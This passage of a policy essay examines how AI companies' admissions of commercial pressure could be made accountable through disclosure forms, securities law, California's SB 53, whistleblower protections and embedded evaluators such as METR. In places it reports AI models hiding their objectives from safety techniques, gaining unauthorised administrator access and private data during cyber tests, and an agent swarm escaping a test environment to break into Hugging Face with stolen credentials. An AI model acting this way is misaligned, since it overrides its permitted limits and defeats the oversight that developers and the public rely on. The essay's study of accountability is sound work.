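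Disclosure can also change behavior before anything is published, as it seems to have done with the polluters, but only if managers know which figure they will have to publish. A manager deciding in June whether to shorten a test might hesitate if the number of days will appear in an August report, whereas a speech about commercial pressure creates no such deadline.

### What an AI company could report

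A disclosure rule could require AI companies to file a short form every quarter, with an entry for each new model. The items below would give outsiders comparable facts about the pressures that insiders describe.

| Subject | What the company reports | How to keep the figure comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Pay tied to launches | The share of pay that depends on release dates, usage or revenue, for everyone who can approve or delay a release | Count bonuses, shares and options, and include the chief executive |
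| Shortened safety tests | Days planned and days spent on each main test before release, with the reason for any difference | Give the plan to a regulator before testing starts |
| Objections to a release | How many written recommendations to delay or restrict the model the company received, and how many it followed | Count those from staff and from outside testers separately |
| Dependence of outside testers | Days of access each tester had, and the share of its income that came from the company | Use one definition of access for all companies |
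| Changes to safety rules | Each safety commitment that the company weakened in the quarter, and which planned releases the old wording would have delayed | Quote the old and new wording side by side |

Each item on the form would need more than one number. Suppose one company plans 40 days of testing and spends 26, while another plans 20 days and spends 20. The first cut its testing by 35% and the second cut nothing, but the first still tested its model for longer. If companies had to report only cuts, they would learn to plan short tests, much as some factories reduced their emissions only on paper.

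The form also has to cover the obvious substitutes, which the Indian rule did not. If it counted bonuses but not shares, a company could pay its release managers in shares. If it covered only public releases, a company could give a model to selected customers first and call that a preview. The disclosure requirement could instead apply from the first time anyone, including the company's own staff, uses the model for real work.

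Some facts are too uncertain for such a form. A question such as "How often did commercial pressure compromise safety?" would have the same problem as the hospital reports, because the people involved might sincerely disagree about the answer, and few others would have seen what happened. Counting the days between two recorded dates requires much less judgement. A regulator can see from the count which test to ask about, but not why the company cut it short.

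Companies could reasonably object that these details might help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. But a form can give the length of a test without revealing its questions, and a company could send the sensitive parts only to a regulator. A stronger objection is that longer tests are not always better. A company with good automated tests might learn more in five days than another does in thirty, so a rule that made thirty days look better could waste time without reducing risk. Readers would also need the test results, and perhaps an independent judgement of how hard the tests were.

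Investors also might not push AI companies toward safety. Shareholders in a mining company have reason to dislike a danger order, which can halt production. Shareholders in an AI company might be pleased to read that it had cut a safety test by two weeks, because it would start earning money from the model sooner. Competitors who read the same form might decide they could get away with cutting their own tests too, which would increase the pressure that disclosure was meant to expose.

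The mortgage figures suggest a way round this, because regulators used them when deciding whether to grant something that banks wanted. A government department could require the form from any company that bids to supply it with AI models, and reject the bid if the company had shortened a required test without a good reason. Large customers such as banks and hospitals could write a similar condition into their contracts. Investors would then have a reason to dislike a shortened test, because the company could lose sales.

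## Admissions made under legal liability

Investors can sue an AI company that misleads them, even if they do not want it to be careful. Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public in November 2026, American securities law required it to describe the risks to its business in a document that its officers and directors signed. If the document was wrong about something important, people who bought the shares and lost money can claim compensation. Olah faced no comparable penalty for what he said at the Vatican.

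### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) put the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

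The gravest warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists "within our organization". The company also wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

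Anthropic also reported that four of its models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at one person's private data. According to the company, nothing it found suggested that the models had aims of their own beyond the work it had set them.

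Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that those models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a blunter statement. By his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is more specific than anything in Olah's speech because it identifies a dangerous activity that competition gives the company a reason to pursue.

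The financial figures help outsiders estimate how strong the pressure is. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of just under $17 billion and about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. If delaying a model by 30 days reduced revenue by 5% over those days, Anthropic would lose about $276 million in revenue at the third quarter's rate, and it would still have to pay for the computers.

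### The mission and who controls it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors over that balance. In a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by an AI model cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

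The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, through a special share with no right to profits. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Outsiders have had trouble checking how the trust works. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) explained that its governing agreement was not public before the share sale.

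Fortune (2026), reporting on a Harvard Law School paper, counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One ended in failure and another had already "melted down once". In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission, and noted that most of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023 soon lost their own seats. Rohan Sharma's Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Investors can learn from a prospectus who holds that authority, but they won't know whether it works until someone tries to use it.

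### Plainer in public, more detailed in the filing

Anthropic's staff have described the danger more starkly in public than the prospectus, which warns of existential risk but gives no probability. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan notes. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk above 10% within a decade. He added that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", The State of AI reported.

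Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He notes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it also understates its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thinks it wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it says that other measures to pace AI development must apply across the industry.

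Mills, by contrast, called the filing "unusually candid". Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills was comparing it with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic's own people believe. The restrained tone may also be sincere. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urged people to avoid "doomerism" and to discuss risks carefully. He also had political reasons for restraint, since Senator Bernie Moreno had accused him of an "alarmist approach" three weeks before the filing (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

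The filing and Olah's remarks also differ partly because they had different audiences. A prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, so Anthropic described even a disaster caused by another company's AI as something that could "adversely affect our business". Bhaskar Chakravorti complained in Fortune that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Olah was plainer about motives, but outsiders can check far more of what is in the filing, including incidents, sums of money and voting rights.

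### How a warning protects the company

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or left out one that investors needed. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly.

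Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Suppose an investor paid $74, and the price fell to $60 when a newspaper revealed that the prospectus had misdescribed the company's safety testing. The investor could claim $14 a share. If the same applied to every share offered, Anthropic would owe $11.55 billion, less any part of the fall that it could prove had another cause.

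This threat is much larger than the embarrassment a misleading speech might cause. The State of AI made a similar point before the filing, calling existential risk an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to put it in a signed document. But Section 11 compensates investors, and only for a fall in the share price. If Anthropic cut a safety test and the shares rose because the model came out early, shareholders would have no loss to claim, however much danger the public was in.

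Warnings can also defeat a lawsuit. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, investors cannot claim that an optimistic forecast misled them if the same document clearly warned them why it might fail. In the best-known example, the prospectus for bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City said that the managers believed the casino would earn enough to repay the debt, but it also described specific reasons it might not. The casino failed to earn enough, the bondholders sued, and in 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them. The court stressed that a warning must address the specific risk, so boilerplate would not have been enough.

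In 1995 Congress added a separate safe harbour for forecasts and other forward-looking statements. It excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic had to rely on the judge-made doctrine for its prospectus. Now that the shares are trading, the statute can protect forecasts in the company's later reports.

The doctrine gives every company a reason to list frightening possibilities, whether or not its leaders take them seriously, so the 69,800 words are weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere. They are also a poor costly signal, because warning investors about a future danger reduces the company's legal risk.

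The insiders' public remarks may also protect Anthropic. An investor who knew the truth when buying the shares cannot recover under Section 11, and courts judge whether an omission mattered in light of the other information available to investors. If an investor claimed that the prospectus hid the company's true estimate of the danger, Anthropic's lawyers could point to Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and Hubinger's posts.

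Opinions also get some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. For example, a company could be liable for saying it believed its testing was adequate without mentioning that the head of testing had objected in writing.

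### Describing a past event as a possible one

A warning protects a company much less when the event has already happened. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned executives that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that investors could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

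The same court went further in a 2023 ruling about Facebook. The company had warned investors that improper use of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused some of that data. The judges held that presenting misuse as only a possibility could mislead investors, even if the company did not yet know that the misuse would hurt it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it. The lower court's two rulings only allowed the lawsuits to continue, so neither established that a company had broken the law.

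These rulings help explain why Anthropic described the four hacking incidents as events that had occurred. Anthropic also wrote that safety measures may fall behind, and the rulings make that sentence more useful to outsiders than it looks. If internal records showed that safety measures had already fallen behind, and that the company had released a model before finishing the safeguards it considered necessary, investors could argue that "may" misled them. They would have a much weaker case over the same sentence in a speech, because the speech would not be part of the registration statement.

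Liability under Section 11 depends on what a registration statement said when it took effect, so the company has a reason to keep correcting it until then. Rijo reports that Anthropic amended its statement on 2 November to say it "may imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It amended the statement again on 10 November to say it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. None of the executives who admitted to commercial pressure in speeches and interviews has updated the admission as precisely.

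### Officials ask for more

The filing drew questions from Congress. On 27 October Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that she was deeply concerned by the risks Anthropic had disclosed. She asked whether its safety controls matched its models' abilities, how raising money from the public would affect the risks, and how much of its growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She requested answers by 3 November, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), but her letter did not delay the offering.

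In mid-November officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reported three requests, which the officials wanted Anthropic to meet before trading began:

- explain how it would manage the existential risks it had warned about, including loss of human control, blackmail by models and unauthorised access to real systems;
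- set an end date for the founders' special voting powers, and disclose more about how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works;
- commit to public reports on how delaying a model's release would affect revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profit.

Maryland's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, said that the retirement security of teachers, firefighters, police and other state workers was at stake. Officials often object to founders' special voting rights, and in June Lierman had joined 12 other state financial officers in a similar letter to SpaceX (Maryland Comptroller, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*, 2026). The request about delays is more unusual. It would replace a general statement about commercial pressure with a dollar figure for what resisting that pressure cost on each delayed model. Such reports could also do harm if investors used them to press for earlier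 releases.

Anthropic had not publicly answered the letter when Eastmoney reported it on 18 November. The shares began trading the next day, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had asked Anthropic to pause the offering until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported. The company opened a line of communication with him, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but it did not pause the offering. These officials can decide what their pension funds buy and can sue if a prospectus misleads them, but they could not stop the sale, which other investors were eager to join.

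### An insider's words as evidence

People outside the stock market can also use an admission in court. American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. The federal rules make an exception when a litigant offers an opponent's statement against that opponent. For a company, this covers statements by people it authorised to speak, and by employees talking about their own work while they still worked there.

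If someone sued Anthropic over harm from one of its models, the exception would probably cover Olah's speech and Amodei's essay. It would probably also cover Hubinger's posts, because alignment is his job. It would not normally cover what Jacob Coxon said after resigning. To rely on former employees, a plaintiff would usually have to call them to testify in court, where the company's lawyers could question them.

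Even an admissible statement may prove little. Suppose a plaintiff claims that Anthropic cut a cybersecurity test from 30 days to 16 because a competitor was about to launch, and that the missing two weeks would have revealed the fault that caused the harm. The plaintiff must show that the company cut the test, that a careful company would not have done so, and that the full test would have prevented the harm. Olah's remark that incentives influence everyone at the labs suggests a motive but proves none of these things, and a judge might keep it from the jury if it seemed more likely to prejudice them than to inform them. A specific admission that the company cut the test because of the launch would prove the first of the three almost by itself.

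A general admission could still show that the company knew about a danger, which can matter when a jury considers punitive damages. It could also help a lawyer justify a demand for internal documents, which cases often depend on. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, it accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. OpenAI replied that it had industry-leading protections. A court would struggle to decide between those accounts without seeing the warnings.

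Insiders' words served as evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*, but the most striking ones were private. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission for profit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had asked himself in a 2017 diary entry what would take him to $1 billion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers drew on the diary in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. The diary is better evidence of motive than a speech about the industry's incentives nine years later, because Brockman wrote it while the founders were arguing over the company's future.

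Musk nevertheless lost in May, when the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding. The case therefore did not resolve whether the diary showed that OpenAI's leaders had done wrong. Time limits for lawsuits often start when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the problem, so a public admission can also protect a company by helping it prove that date.

### California's rule on misleading statements

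Securities law mostly covers what companies tell investors, but SB 53, California's AI transparency law, also covers what they tell the public. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Both prohibitions apply to speeches and interviews as well as official reports.

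The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The developer's model must be foreseeably capable of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover a misleading remark about ordinary chatbot errors. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, Anthropic walked back a letter to Congress that had attributed hacking by Claude to a misconfiguration. Even if such a letter concerned catastrophic risk, a court would have to decide whether the explanation was reasonable when the company gave it.

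Olah's admission creates almost no risk under SB 53, because it was general and probably true. Staying silent about a particular decision is also fairly safe, unless the silence makes the company's other statements misleading. The main risk comes from false reassurance. For example, an executive who claimed that commercial pressure had never shortened a test for biological weapons risk could break the law if records showed otherwise. The law therefore makes denials more trustworthy but doesn't require anyone to confess, and a cautious company can avoid trouble by staying vague.

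Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The company would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about the penalty.

### What the tobacco companies' concession changed

Cigarette makers denied or disputed for decades that smoking causes disease. In October 1999 Philip Morris, the largest American manufacturer, acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. Smokers who sued could quote this statement, but the company could also argue that everyone knew the danger and that smokers had accepted it.

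Courts had accepted that defence before the concession. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against cigarette makers on the ground that people had long known smoking was dangerous. A year later the Supreme Court of Texas accepted the same argument about the general health risks, though it did not accept that people had always known cigarettes were addictive. These courts asked what the public knew when the smoker started, often in the 1950s or earlier, so a website published in 1999 could add little to the defence.

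The concession did not win many cases for smokers either. It made the general link between smoking and cancer harder to dispute, but companies still argued that something else had caused a particular person's cancer, or that the person had chosen to smoke. Plaintiffs relied heavily on internal documents showing that executives had known about the danger while publicly casting doubt on it. In 2001 a Los Angeles jury awarded Richard Boeken, a smoker with lung cancer, $3 billion in punitive damages against Philip Morris, which the courts later cut to $50 million.

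A late concession can do little to protect a company. In the federal government's case against the major cigarette manufacturers, Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades, in violation of racketeering law. The companies argued that they had changed, but she found that they were likely to continue deceiving people and ordered them to publish corrective statements.

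A smaller manufacturer, Liggett, had made a more useful admission in 1997. To settle lawsuits by 22 states, it acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over internal documents and help the states against the other companies. The admission helped the states because it came with evidence.

AI companies have started admitting danger much earlier in their industry's history than tobacco companies did. This may make it harder for future plaintiffs to prove that a company hid the general danger, but easier to prove that it knew. The defence that everyone knew about the danger should work less well than it did for tobacco, at least against people who never chose to use the product. Smokers buy their cigarettes, but someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used a chatbot.

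## Whether admissions open AI companies to inspection

Lawsuits tend to reveal a company's internal records only years after the decisions they describe. Employees and independent evaluators working inside the company could tell outsiders about those decisions much sooner. If candour about incentives leads to accountability, candid companies should be making it easier for both groups to report what they see.

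### What employees asked for in 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that unusual corporate structures would not be enough to change this. The companies knew much more than the public about the dangers of their models and had only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could have disclosed these dangers, but confidentiality agreements stopped many of them. Ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

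All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left, signed by name. He had refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result, so he risked far more by giving his warning than an executive does by giving a speech. He later told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

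The signatories asked the companies for four specific things.

| Request | Company policy | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away shares already earned | OpenAI released former staff from such agreements in May 2024. Anthropic promised that October not to let them discourage people from raising safety concerns | California bars contracts that stop certain safety staff from going to the authorities |
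| Provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic set up internal channels | California requires an internal channel at large developers, and the EU's AI regulator runs its own |
| Support open criticism, including in public, if staff protect trade secrets | Depends on the company's culture | No general requirement |
| Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No clear promise | The EU protects this in limited circumstances, but California's AI law does not |

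California's SB 53 is probably the most important of these laws for the leading labs. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law does not protect them if they tell a journalist, and an engineer on another team who discovers the problem may not qualify.

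The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They also protect some people who go public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares, because American law bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An Anthropic employee who thinks a safety claim misled investors can now report it more safely than one who only thinks the model is dangerous.

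The companies and legislators have therefore largely met the first request and partly met the second. The signatories got much less on the last two, which matter most when managers disagree that there is a problem. Executives' admissions can explain little of this progress. OpenAI changed its agreements after press coverage, shortly before the letter came out, and California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any of the 2026 admissions.

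### Speaking out at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

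The next day, Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon with his posts about the risk of extinction and said that Coxon was right. Few companies preparing to sell shares would welcome such a reply, so it suggests that staff at Anthropic can be blunt about the danger. Amodei was more reassuring when a television interviewer raised the subject. The weekend after the resignation, he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, but the two reasons he gave were the recent speed of AI progress and an incident at OpenAI.

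Outsiders could check very little of what any of them said. Coxon predicted that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But his warning was about the direction of both companies, not a particular test or release, and his colleague agreed in equally general terms.

The dispute at OpenAI was about what employees could tell METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had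 worked on the company's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

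The researchers gave different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

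Both sides could be partly right, since a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell without the evidence, which OpenAI has not published. Either way, remaining employees who don't know which conversation with METR got a colleague fired have a reason to keep all their conversations with METR short. SB 53 would offer them little protection, because METR is not among the recipients it names.

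The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access. METR's *Updates* include a 22 October report for which a METR employee and a Redwood Research researcher spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing the report, although the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

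### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) admitted that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" in which AI becomes more dangerous. He also committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

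On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

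Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to what its own risk assessors have. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's publications. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, as cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

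METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, and under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own Anthropic shares. In August METR announced it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can pay its staff without Anthropic's help. But Amodei described the arrangement as a unilateral commitment, and no law requires Anthropic to keep it.

### What METR found

METR's most important publication so far came out on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units in which use of its models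 is measured), which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence was an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's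 internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

METR also checked Anthropic's public risk report from August, in which the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

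The public sentence was probably true but misleading. If the best estimate was 1.97 and its error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the real figure was above 2 would be 46%. A reader of the public report would have thought that chance much lower, and could not have discovered the problem without the private version.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had reached the policy's threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic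 had already told investors to expect the change three days before the review came out.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help a less careful company do the same. But a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies without reading the redacted passages.

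METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, but no other expert outside the company could examine the evidence. Having to trust METR instead of Anthropic is an improvement if METR is more independent, but readers still can't check the evidence themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had described this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because other accountants have agreed on what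 the books should contain. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and will find it hard to develop them if they can't show one another their evidence.

Earlier redactions had done less damage. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. By November, METR had more access to Anthropic but had to leave out more of the important information.

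However, the November assessment is not a fair test of the terms announced in October, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, not just a few narrow categories. Work on the assessment had started two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. If Anthropic redacts as much from METR's next assessment under the new terms, the categories are broader than they sound.

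### The comparison with bank supervisors

Two critics objected to the whole arrangement within days of Amodei's essay. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and too easy to remove. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Gyges also examined METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which the companies sell. It grew out of an organisation that received money from the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and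 is married to the company's president. METR later received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and thought Amodei's concern was genuine. But Karpf argued that supervisors work in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would probably come from the company's investors. He thought the arrangement looked more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that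 collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, than like bank supervision.

The comparison with banks supports the critics' point about removal. American bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss, have a legal right to see its records, can order it to stop a dangerous practice, and can have its executives removed.

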